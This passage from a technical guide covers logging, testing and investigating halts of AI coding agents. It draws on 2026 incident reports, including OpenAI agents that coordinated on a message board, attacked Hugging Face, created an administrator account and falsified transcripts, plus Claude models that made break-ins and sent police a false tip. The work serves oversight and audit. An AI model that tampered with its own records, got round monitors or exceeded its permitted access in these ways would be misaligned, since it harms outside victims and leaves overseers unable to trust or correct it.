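The times in a halt record often come from several machines. In the deletion case, the harness issued the order at 14:10:52.318 and the repository stopped accepting the credential at 14:11:31.450, a gap of 39 seconds. If the repository's clock was 30 seconds fast, the real gap was only 9 seconds. The gap between order and receipt was 13 milliseconds, so a clock error of 20 milliseconds could make the receipt appear to come before the order.

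Each entry should therefore carry three values:

- *A sequence number* gives the order of entries from one recorder, even if its clock is wrong. It does not show how much time passed between them.
- *Monotonic time* comes from a clock that only moves forward, so it measures short intervals reliably. It usually starts again when the machine restarts, and readings from two machines are not comparable.
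- *UTC* lets a reader compare machines, but an administrator or a time server can correct the clock and make it jump.

NIST's control AU-8 requires entries to use UTC or a known offset from it, and requires each organisation to decide how precise the times must be. Brezinski and Killalea recommend noting how far each machine's clock differs from UTC. That difference changes as clocks drift. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, so the company should measure the difference at the time of the halt rather than weeks later.

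The recorder can do this by asking the other machine for its time. If the recorder sends the question at time *a*, the other machine answers with time *b*, and the answer arrives at time *c*, then:

difference = b − (a + c)/2, with an error of at most (c − a)/2

Suppose the recorder requests the time from the repository at 14:12:00.000 and receives the reply "14:12:30.020" at 14:12:00.040. The repository's clock is 30 seconds ahead of the recorder's, give or take 20 milliseconds. The record should keep the original times and add the measured difference, because a later reader may need to check the correction.

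Coarse times can also hide the order of events. OpenAI's table gives times only to the minute, and two separate actions by its agents on 12 July share the time 17:06. A reader can't tell from the table which came first. (The underlying logs may well be more precise.)

### A halt made of many acts

OpenAI needed more than a month to get from its first decision about stopping to its last known shutdown. OpenAI's account shows how many separate records such a halt needs:

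| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff advised against stopping an evaluation run | The evidence they saw, who advised, who decided, and when to look again |
| 5 July | Took a service offline, preserved its storage and revoked agents' credentials | The time of each act, a hash of the preserved storage, and a list of the credentials |
| 19–20 July | Began stopping active runs, then blocked new ones | A stop time for each run, the time of the block, and what the agents left behind |
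| 23 July | Had reports that all workloads using the model family were shut down by this date | Who reported it, what list they worked from, and who checked |
| 25 July | Stopped training and use of the main model and models derived from it | A list of those models, and which jobs had still been running |
| 29 July | Found another version of the model and shut it down | How long it had run, who used it, and why earlier checks missed it |

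The 27 June decision to let the run continue is the easiest to leave unrecorded, because nothing was stopped. Axios reports that on-call staff "determined" that the run could continue, but OpenAI writes that they "advised" that it could, so it is unclear who made the decision. The decision is also missing from OpenAI's table of key technical events, so it has no published time.

The record of a decision not to halt needs almost the same fields as the record of a halt, including the evidence, the rule or judgment applied, and the name of the person responsible. It also needs a condition for reviewing the decision, such as a second alert or a set time. The responders on 27 June had linked the alert to an improvised message board that the agents were using, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the board's significance in early July. A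 written decision with the evidence attached might have helped them. Such a record could also matter legally, since Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

Artifactory, the service that OpenAI took offline on 5 July, supplied agents with software packages. Heavy use by the agents had already made it unavailable late on 4 July, so a record with a single stop time would mix the failure with the ordered shutdown. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. An investigator would want to know who approved the restart and what tests they relied on.

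The evaluations have no single stop time either. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping runs of ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test involved, at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. They had fully blocked new launches by 20 July. OpenAI's account gives no time for the end of the last active run. Stopping the runs left some of the agents' access in place. An agent had created an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July, and the account existed until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after responders began stopping runs.

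The phrase "reported shut down" on 23 July needed checking. Two days later OpenAI stopped training and use of the main model, so either some jobs had continued or the earlier report covered a narrower set of workloads. On 29 July OpenAI found one more version with little traffic. Comparing the list of shutdowns with an independent source, such as the system that assigns processors to jobs, would give better confirmation because an overlooked version of the model would still appear there.

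This account of the stop decisions comes mainly from OpenAI, which brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' transcripts but did not assess how effective the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were.

OpenAI has since changed who must act and how quickly. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If the staff it pages can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools that halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and end them if nobody answers an alert.

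An agent making five tool calls a second makes 9,000 in half an hour, so the time people take to decide matters far more than an 80-millisecond acknowledgement. The new rule also makes it harder to decide against halting. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to real activity by the agents and still advised that stopping was not required. Under the new rule, a finding like that would normally lead to a pause.

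## Testing whether the record would hold

Whoever approves the coding agent for use should first see its halt record tested with deliberate failures, because a design review is unlikely to find every fault. Qishuai Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes software that checks an agent's actions before they run. Testing revealed four defects in that software, all of which design review had missed. One defect made two functions fail every time, but the software treated each failure as a refusal, so it only looked stricter than before.

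### Preparing the tests

The tests are destructive, so the company should run them on a copy with no route to the live system. When Jing switched off a sandbox for one comparison, two test commands reached the live software through a network share and deleted a protected file. A routine check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

A script should stand in for the model and send the harness a fixed list of requests. A real model chooses its own steps, which makes it hard to know what the log should contain.

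The tester also has to confirm that each fault took place. One of Jing's simulated faults silently stopped working after a change to the software, and the share of faults that the software appeared to handle safely fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, for reasons unrelated to how it handled them. An error that made the results look better would be worse. For example, if a kill command never reaches the recorder, the log will be complete only because the recorder was not interrupted.

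*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends also running recovery tests on a deliberately naive system, which should fail them. Dai and colleagues used a similar control when they compared 199 clean records with ledgers from the wrong runs. Their check flagged all 199, so the lack of false alarms in their 84-run test was not because the check was too loose to flag anything.

### Crashes, full disks and broken networks

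The tester starts by killing the recorder at random moments while the script sends requests. Another machine keeps a list of the entries that the recorder reported as durable. After each restart, a program checks that every entry on the list is in the log. A common failure is that the recorder reports an entry as durable while it is still in the recorder's own buffer.

Random kills can miss short but important gaps, so the tester should time some kills to fall within them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for at least one kill between an external effect and its durable record. In the deletion case, the tester would kill the harness after the repository has deleted a file but before the harness has logged the result. The log should then show a request with no result, and the restarted harness should check whether the file still exists. A badly designed harness might restart its count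 from zero and let the agent delete 50 more files.

Killing a program leaves the operating system's memory intact, so a power cut needs a separate test. SQLite's developers simulate power cuts because they consider real ones impractical. A test program crashes partway through a write, while a substitute file layer reorders and damages whatever the program had not yet flushed. In another version, they repeat the job with the crash set slightly later each time, until the job finishes without reaching it.

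Nobody can test every possible crash, because a crash during an operation with *n* disk writes can leave up to 2ⁿ different states, which is more than a million for 20 writes. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) therefore simulates a crash only after each point where a program has asked for its data to be saved. For a halt log, this means simulating a crash after every flush. The expected result is the same as for a kill. If the test fails, a likely cause is that the recorder started a new file without flushing its directory. The simulation assumes that the drive carries out flush commands, so someone should also cut power to the real hardware a few dozen times.

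To test how the harness handles a full disk, the tester leaves room for a few more entries while the script keeps requesting deletions. The harness should refuse any deletion it can't record, switch to its second log and alert an engineer. An order to halt should still work. The typical fault is that the recorder ignores the error. SQLite's developers run each disk-error test twice, once with a single error and once with an error that persists. They also cause errors during recovery from a crash. A halt recorder needs the same test, since a failing disk may have caused the crash.

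For the network test, the tester disconnects outside storage just before a halt. The harness should begin stopping the agent within its 100-millisecond limit, and the entries should arrive later with both times. The tester should repeat this with a server that accepts connections but never answers, because a harness that handles a refused connection may still wait for a reply that never comes while the agent keeps working.

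### Every kind of halt

The tester next triggers each kind of halt: the deletion rule, an engineer's order, a spending limit and a memory limit. The tester should also cause a crash, because the record has to distinguish a crash from a halt. Some runs should include complications, such as two stop orders at almost the same moment, a child agent still at work, or a job the agent has scheduled for later. In one run, staff should receive an alert and let the agent continue, since that decision also needs a record.

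A colleague who did not see the tests then reads only the records. For each run, they state what triggered the halt, who or what ordered it, and what kept running. They should get every run right. If they get one wrong, it is usually because two causes leave the same record, as with exit code 137.

### Tampering with a copy

To test for tampering, a tester copies a finished log and removes, changes or invents entries at the beginning, middle and end. The verifier should reject every altered copy and accept the original. Verifiers can have serious gaps, as journald's did, so the tests should include a log that the tester has resealed with the machine's current key.

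These edits test only whether alterations to the log can be detected. A log that omits events can still pass, as Zhao proved, so a company that ran only these tests could approve a harness that fails to log one deletion in ten. The tester should therefore also modify the harness to leave out a refusal in some runs and invent a successful test in others. Only a comparison with the proxy's and kernel recorder's logs can expose these omissions and inventions.

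Repeated text can cause the comparison to miss an alteration. In one test, the check that Dai and colleagues used for omissions missed 14 of the 72 alterations it could have caught. In 12 of those cases, the record held a second copy of the altered text, and the check matched that copy instead. The tester should find out beforehand where each record contains repeated text.

Shortening the log needs its own test because the halt is recorded at the end. The tester removes the last entry, then the last ten, then everything after the 51st request. In another run, they cut the log and let the recorder resume, which journald's verifier once failed to detect. The verifier should report that the log stops short of the latest heartbeat or checkpoint. A poor verifier checks only the remaining entries and reports success. According to Dörre and Ottenhues, journald's verifier reports the period it could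 verify, so the tester should compare the end of that period with the time of the halt.

To test whether a forked log would be detected, the company signs two versions with different endings, gives one to its auditor and the other to the customer, and asks both to verify their copies. A witness should refuse to countersign one version, or comparing checkpoints should reveal the conflict. The test fails if the auditor and customer each check only their own copy and report success, which is likely if nobody is assigned to compare them.

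Finally, someone outside the company verifies the log without the company's help. They get the log from the auditor's deposit and the decryption key from the law firm, and they use the company's published public key and instructions. They should reach the correct account of the halt using software the company did not write. The likely problems are missing keys and undocumented formats, and the test fails if the outsider needs to ask the company anything.

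### Planting known events

Omissions are hard to find because nobody has a list of what is missing, so the tester plants known events. The tester creates 30 decoy files, has the script delete them, and keeps the names and times where neither the agent nor the engineers can read them. The tester then checks whether all 30 deletions appear in every log that should record them.

The script should delete decoys in every way the agent could, including through the delete tool, a shell script, a child agent and a scheduled job. Writing test lines directly into the log is easier, but it shows only that the log stores entries, not that the recorder detects deletions.

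Test lines are still useful for continuous monitoring. Grafana Labs' *Loki Canary* describes a program that writes known lines to a log store and checks the store's count. Grafana Labs' *Loki's path to GA* reports that a few lines went missing from the live feed during one software update, but a later query found them in storage. A monitor should therefore check again before it reports a loss. The example in dc-tec's *Audit canary missing* writes an event every 60 seconds and uses a 15-minute alert window. That window is too long for an agent that can delete 50 files in 10 minutes, so the company should shorten it to two or three minutes.

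Target's *Synthetics* suggests tagging planted events so they don't set off real alerts. This suits routine monitoring, but a dishonest operator could make sure the recorder never drops a tagged event. The decoy files should therefore look like any others.

The number of decoys determines how small a loss the test can detect. If a recorder loses a fraction *p* of entries at random, all *k* decoys survive with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With 30 decoys, all would survive about 4% of the time at a 10% loss and 74% of the time at a 1% loss. To detect the 1% loss as reliably as the 10% loss, the tester would need about 300 decoys.

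### Whether the log keeps up under load

A recorder that passes on a quiet machine may still lose entries on a busy one. Jing's software logs the decision on each action, its execution, a receipt and a closing entry. When actions ran one at a time, the log was complete. When several programs wrote at once, entries silently disappeared, and finding an entry became slow as the log grew:

| Measurement | Original software | After a fix |
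|---|---|---|
| Entries lost with 2 writers | 9.66% | 0 |
| Entries lost with 4 writers | 21.93% | 0 |
| Entries lost with 8 writers | 31.32% | 0 |
| Time to find a recent entry among 50,000 | 163.83 ms | 0.83 ms |
| Time to find the oldest entry among 50,000 | 676 ms | 228 ms |

To stop the losses, Jing made each program lock the file, write its entry in one operation and flush it. Five repetitions at each number of writers then lost nothing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. An operator also needs a separate check that counts broken lines.

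The delay matters because the software looks up approvals in the log before it lets an action run. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce about 50,000 lines within a month or two. Reading backward from the end made recent entries quick to find, but the slowest look-ups in a mixed workload became about 30% slower. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly asking for very old entries.

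Jing also ran the software for about 24 hours before and after this change. The delay grew by 50 milliseconds per 10,000 log lines before the change and by 25 after it. Much of the remaining growth came from the test program, which itself read the whole log to fetch one recent entry. In a six-hour run with a corrected test program, the delay still grew by 4.6 milliseconds per 10,000 lines, and Jing could not explain why.

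All these tests ran on one Windows computer, and none lasted longer than a day, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much another system would lose. They are still a good reason to test that system with several writers.

Kernel recorders can lose even more when their queue of waiting events overflows. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) describes tests in which one program generated events rapidly for 30 seconds. Sysdig, a monitoring tool, lost about a third of events on machines with one processor core and more than 98% on machines with 32. A company should run its load test on the same type of machine that the agent will use, because one with more cores may lose more events.

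### How much a clean result proves

Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failing and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is more than 30

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. If 300 kills lose no durable entry, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 84 clean records that Dai and colleagues checked without a false alarm give a bound of about 3.6% on the false-alarm rate. That bound is optimistic because the 84 runs repeated the same 14 tasks and so were not fully independent. Jing's five clean repetitions with eight writers are too few for the shortcut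 of dividing 3 by the number of runs, and under the exact formula up to 45% of such repetitions could still lose an entry.

A count of zero also depends on how hard the tester looked, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials. For example, a program that skips broken lines when it reads a record, and then checks only the remaining lines, will always count zero broken lines.

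The bound fails against an adversary because it assumes that future cases resemble the trials. An intruder who wants to shorten the log will remove the entries written since the last heartbeat, and 300 random cuts may include few cases like that. The attacking model that Dai and colleagues used failed in all 65 attempts with new wording, which by the same formula would suggest a success rate below 4.6%, but it succeeded in all 35 attempts once it repeated genuine sentences instead.

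*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same point about attacks that plant instructions in text an AI model reads. Fixed attacks give a baseline, but a capable attacker will study the defence and adapt. The company should therefore give outside testers the design, the verifier's code and administrator rights on the agent's test machine. The testers' report should list what they tried and what worked, because a percentage would mean little.

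### Acceptance table for the deletion case

The company should agree on the pass marks before testing, because a failed test would give people a reason to lower them. The numbers below are suggestions. A failure in any row should delay approval until the company has fixed the fault and repeated the test.

| Property | Test | Pass mark | Who runs it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | 300 random kills, aimed kills, and a simulated power cut after every flush | No entry reported as durable is missing | Engineers who did not write the recorder | Every new version |
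| Durability on real hardware | 30 power cuts | No entry reported as durable is missing | Operations staff | Before first use and after hardware changes |
| Safe failure | Full disk, disconnected storage and a silent log server | No unrecorded deletion; the harness starts each halt within 100 milliseconds | Engineers who did not write the harness | Every new version |
| Clear cause | Every kind of halt, plus a crash and a decision not to halt | A reader identifies the cause, the source of the order and what kept running in every run | A colleague outside the engineering team | Every three months and after any rule change |
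| Completeness | 300 decoy deletions, by every route | The kernel log contains all 300, and every other log contains those it should cover | The auditor | Before first use, then yearly |
| Completeness under load | Eight writers at twice the busiest expected rate | No lost or broken entries | Operations staff | Every new version |
| Continuous logging | One test line a minute | An alert within three minutes if a line is missing | An automatic check in the separate cloud account | All the time |
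| Integrity | Removed, changed and invented entries, and shortened logs | The verifier rejects every altered copy and accepts every original | The auditor | Every new version of the verifier |
| Honest recording | A harness that omits or invents entries before sealing them | Comparison with the outside logs finds every false record | The auditor | Every new version of the harness |
| One version for everyone | Two signed logs with different endings | The readers find the conflict within a day | The auditor and the customer | Yearly |
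| Independent verification | A log and instructions, with no help from the company | The correct account of the halt within two working days | An outside expert | Yearly |
| Resistance to attack | An attempt to hide or forge a halt with full knowledge of the design | No undetected method remains after fixes and a second attempt | Outside security testers | Yearly and after major changes |

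## Investigating an incident from its records

An investigator who settles on a cause before checking what is missing from a halt record can reach the wrong conclusion, even if the record has passed every test. The safest approach is to copy the records first and explain the incident last.

### From copying to conclusion

An investigator of the halt on 18 November would:

1. Freeze the evidence by stopping automatic deletion, then copy every log, including those that outside parties hold.
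2. Hash each copy and give the list of hashes to someone outside the investigation.
3. Log everyone who handles a copy, with the time and the reason.
4. Verify the hash chains, tags and checkpoints.
5. Compare independent records in both directions.
6. Build a single timeline.
7. Mark the gaps in it.
8. Test rival explanations.
9. State the cause, the records that support it and the records that are missing.

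The first three steps let someone outside the investigation repeat the work. The investigator keeps one copy unopened and works on another. If the customer's expert later doubts a finding, they can hash the unopened copy, check the hash against the list and redo the analysis from the same bytes. The handling log should also record when each copy was made, since someone could have altered the original between the halt and the copying.

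If a log fails a check in step 4, the investigator should note which entries have lost their protection and keep them, because entries with a broken chain may still match an outside record. If a check succeeds, the investigator should note which entries it covered and whose keys and checkpoints it relied on.

For step 5, the investigator looks up each deletion from the harness's log in the kernel recorder's log, then does the reverse. Zhao points out that the two passes test what financial auditors call occurrence (the logged deletions happened) and completeness (the deletions that happened were logged).

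Each line of the timeline should give the original time, the clock correction, the margin of error and the source. If the margins of two events overlap, their times can't show which came first, but an investigator can sometimes infer the order logically. For example, the harness must have issued the stop order before the process manager received it, whatever their clocks show.

A gap in the records needs its own line stating when it started, when it ended and which recorder was affected. Without that line, a reader will assume the agent was idle while the recorder wasn't recording.

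### Three verdicts

Zhao argues that an auditor can check a claim about an agent only if someone first fixes four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log. For a claim that every action met a policy, the possible verdicts are:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one authentic action broke the policy.
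- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records cover every action, and each action met the policy.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

Zhao applies them to an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The narrower, testable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission that named the recipient and the attachment and that a person had approved beforehand.

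An auditor who has only the agent's settings must return "undecidable", because settings show what the agent could send, not what it sent. For one email, the records from the agent's log, the authorisation server and the mail gateway all match. That email met the policy, but verifying the claim about March still requires the same match for every other email.

For another email, the gateway logged the delivery and the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation, but the authorisation server's log has no matching permission. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

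An operator may present a verdict of "undecidable" as an acquittal, and a critic may treat the missing log as proof of guilt. Zhao avoids both readings by reporting a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The method is still a proposal, illustrated with constructed records, and Zhao has not tested how reliably auditors reach the right verdict with it.

### Did the deletion rule halt the agent?

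Zhao's definitions cover compliance with a policy, so they need adapting to a claim about a cause. In the deletion case, a testable claim would be "On 18 November 2026, the harness stopped the coding agent's main process because a 51st deletion request exceeded 'Deletion rate', version 4, and nothing else had stopped the process first."

The investigator could call this claim supported if records from outside the harness show that the request exceeded the limit and that the harness's order arrived before the process ended. Any records that would reveal another cause must also be complete and show no such cause. An authentic record of fewer than 50 completed deletions, or of something else ending the process first, would contradict the claim. In any other case, the claim is undecidable.

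Before looking, the investigator writes down what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion rule | Fifty deletions in the kernel log within 10 minutes, a 51st request in the proxy's log, then the harness's stop order in the process manager's log | All of these |
| An engineer's order | A stop order in the authorisation server's log | No order, and no gap in the log |
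| A memory limit | A message from the kernel about a forced kill | No message |
| A crash of the machine | Missing heartbeats or a higher restart count | Heartbeats continue and the count is unchanged |
| The agent finished its task | A last reply from the model with no tool call | The last reply requests a deletion |

This evidence supports the claim if the reader trusts the company's recorders. A reader who had only the harness's log could not tell whether the claim was true, because that log could have left out an earlier order from an engineer.

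The investigator would also be unable to confirm or refute the claim if the authorisation server's log for that hour were lost. If that log instead showed an engineer's order that the process manager carried out at 14:10:52.200, the order would contradict the claim. The rule would still have fired a tenth of a second later, so the investigator should report both orders and say which one took effect.

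The customer's verdict may differ from the company's, because the company runs the proxy, the kernel recorder and the authorisation server. Zhao counts a server as an independent writer when another team in the same firm runs it, but a customer in a dispute with the whole company has good reason not to rely on such a server. The model provider can confirm the 51st request and the repository's host can confirm that the file survived, but neither saw the stop order. The cause of the halt is therefore undecidable for the customer, though this may not matter much if the customer only wants to know whether the invoice still exists.

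### A large investigation: July 2026

The outside study of OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how much investigators can learn from incomplete records. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

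The researchers relied on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up over 70,000 messages and files.

#### How complete the records were

To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one:

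| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript had already ended | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had wiped that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent or its script, but not the action | 1 |
| Found the agent's script, but not when it posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The categories add up to 101, although the report describes a sample of 100 with 93 exact matches and six partial ones. The researchers concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. In a sample of 100, 93 exact matches are consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

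The same kind of test had revealed a much larger gap on the second visit, when the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, the researchers could at first trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced roughly 30% of them. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the researchers already had. Without the test, the researchers might have drawn conclusions from less than a third of the activity.

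The test starts with messages on the board and looks for them in the transcripts, so it can reveal a missing transcript. The researchers later built a database of messages from the transcripts. It gave them more context for each message, but they note that it could not have revealed an agent whose transcript they lacked.

The last line of a log may not show when a system halted. The three late messages came between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their agents' transcripts had ended. In the longest case, a background script wrote the message, so the agent itself may have stopped while its container kept running.

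Container resets caused other losses. Two messages on the board came from wiped periods. The same agent had sent both, and when it later found them, it noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The researchers used a separate method to estimate that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example after running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming each step took equally long.

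To check the method, they hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such checks, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the checks are weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The times the agents had seen were right to within seconds, and the estimates in between to within a few minutes.

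This is good enough to show when agents joined the attack, but not whether an agent's last action came before or after a stop order, because the two can be a fraction of a second apart.

#### Altered records

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The researchers discovered this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. The later search also missed at least one case they knew about, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

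The message board is also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under study, and agents had administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July. The researchers thought agents had probably not altered the board in any important way, because they saw attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded. But they had no transcripts from those last days. A copy made on 13 July would have removed this doubt.

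#### The runs that ended together

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI model had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators.

The agents may have used up their budgets, but they belonged to two batches with different start times, and the researchers saw no messages about many agents running out together. The researchers think some outside process probably killed the agents unexpectedly. The logging may instead have failed, since an unknown share of the transcripts were cut off early. The researchers did not examine the ends of these transcripts. But activity on the board also dropped, which suggests that many agents really did stop.

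By Zhao's standard, the records support the claim that a large group of agents stopped, but the cause is undecidable. The records lack a log from whatever system started and ended the runs. Even a one-line entry giving the reason for the stop and the source of the order might have established the cause.

### Letting AI read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. In each of twelve searches, the agents went through every transcript looking for one behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 in credits that the work used, and raised the researchers' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

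The AI readers made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One drew a chart that left out a large amount of data. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers had no time to study the results of some searches.

The model was often biased in favor of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change.

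Counts also depended on the wording of the instructions. The final search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria had produced estimates of around 50%. Reports that cite a percentage from an AI reader should therefore include the exact question it was asked.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but not the risk of ordinary errors. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, readers from three developers all missed some altered records.

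The case for using AI is that nearly everything would otherwise have gone unread. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation in six days would have been completely infeasible without AI, and that better prompts reduced some of the problems. They believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Using an AI to read records is safest when a person can check its answer quickly. If the AI reports that a message came from a particular action in a particular transcript, a researcher can open the transcript and check. A summary of an agent's motives is much harder to check, and so is a report that a search found nothing.

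Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a break-in. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. The AI agents it used for the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January.

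Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful control, but by the formula for clean trials, a search that finds all four could still miss up to about half of such incidents. The four cases also came from tests that one partner had built, so they may have been unusually alike. A better control would plant several dozen varied examples among the transcripts before the search.

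### Who chose the data, and who could redact

OpenAI limited the July study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The researchers could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

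OpenAI's staff also selected the transcripts. On 3 August the researchers asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limits. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying the full set would take much longer to assemble. It provided the larger set after the completeness test showed how little of the activity the first set contained. A specific figure for what was missing may have persuaded OpenAI more than a general request for access.

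OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed details of how the researchers estimated the activity lost to resets, so outsiders can't check their estimate of 3% to 4%. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is good practice for any outside investigation, because without it readers can't tell a redaction from a gap in the evidence.

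The researchers took no payment apart from the credits. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

Critics argued online against calling such a report independent. OpenAI controlled access and redactions, and could decline to invite the same people next time. Some objected that the study covered only one week of activity that had begun earlier and continued afterwards. Others objected to using a model from the incident as a reader. One proposal was to give investigators legal powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

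Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data, and that a limited outside study was much better than the company's account alone. The criticism is strongest for the questions that OpenAI ruled out, which the researchers could not answer however careful they were. It is weaker for the completeness test, which used a random sample and exposed a fault in OpenAI's own selection.

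OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as 37 pages long, almost all text, and without the prompt that the agents received. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so no independent party has reconciled the two accounts of the incident.

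OpenAI learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. An investigator who asked only OpenAI for records on 17 July would have had no reason to look for an attack.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR for its own four incidents. The terms cover transcripts from outside the incident period and allow employees to share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

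### Three smaller cases

#### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models should not have taken on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form and working around a restriction to reach paid data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and that it notified each government agency involved. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request, so it is hard for outsiders to compare its account with anyone else's.

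Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police confirmed receiving the tip, dated 18 July. They had flagged it as spam and not passed it on for investigation. According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been carrying out example tasks on random web pages and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

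In Anthropic's copy, the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An investigator with only the police's record might have concluded that the model had ignored an explicit ban on forms.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Such a delay also affects how long a company should keep its logs. A recorder that saved full detail only after a halt would probably have reduced this run to a summary before anyone knew to investigate it.

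#### An inquiry from public data

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour study by a team from the firm Asymmetric Security. The team examined reports that OpenAI agents had probed Australian government sites and other organisations between March and September. They used only public material, such as web archives, reports from a website-scanning service and a saved copy of a deleted wiki message.

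The team separated attempts from successes. Archived requests show attempts to fetch hidden configuration files from one research site and to make a US education database return extra rows. The team found no evidence that either had worked. Other records show that agents reached test versions of several websites and retrieved data, all of it public as far as the team knew.

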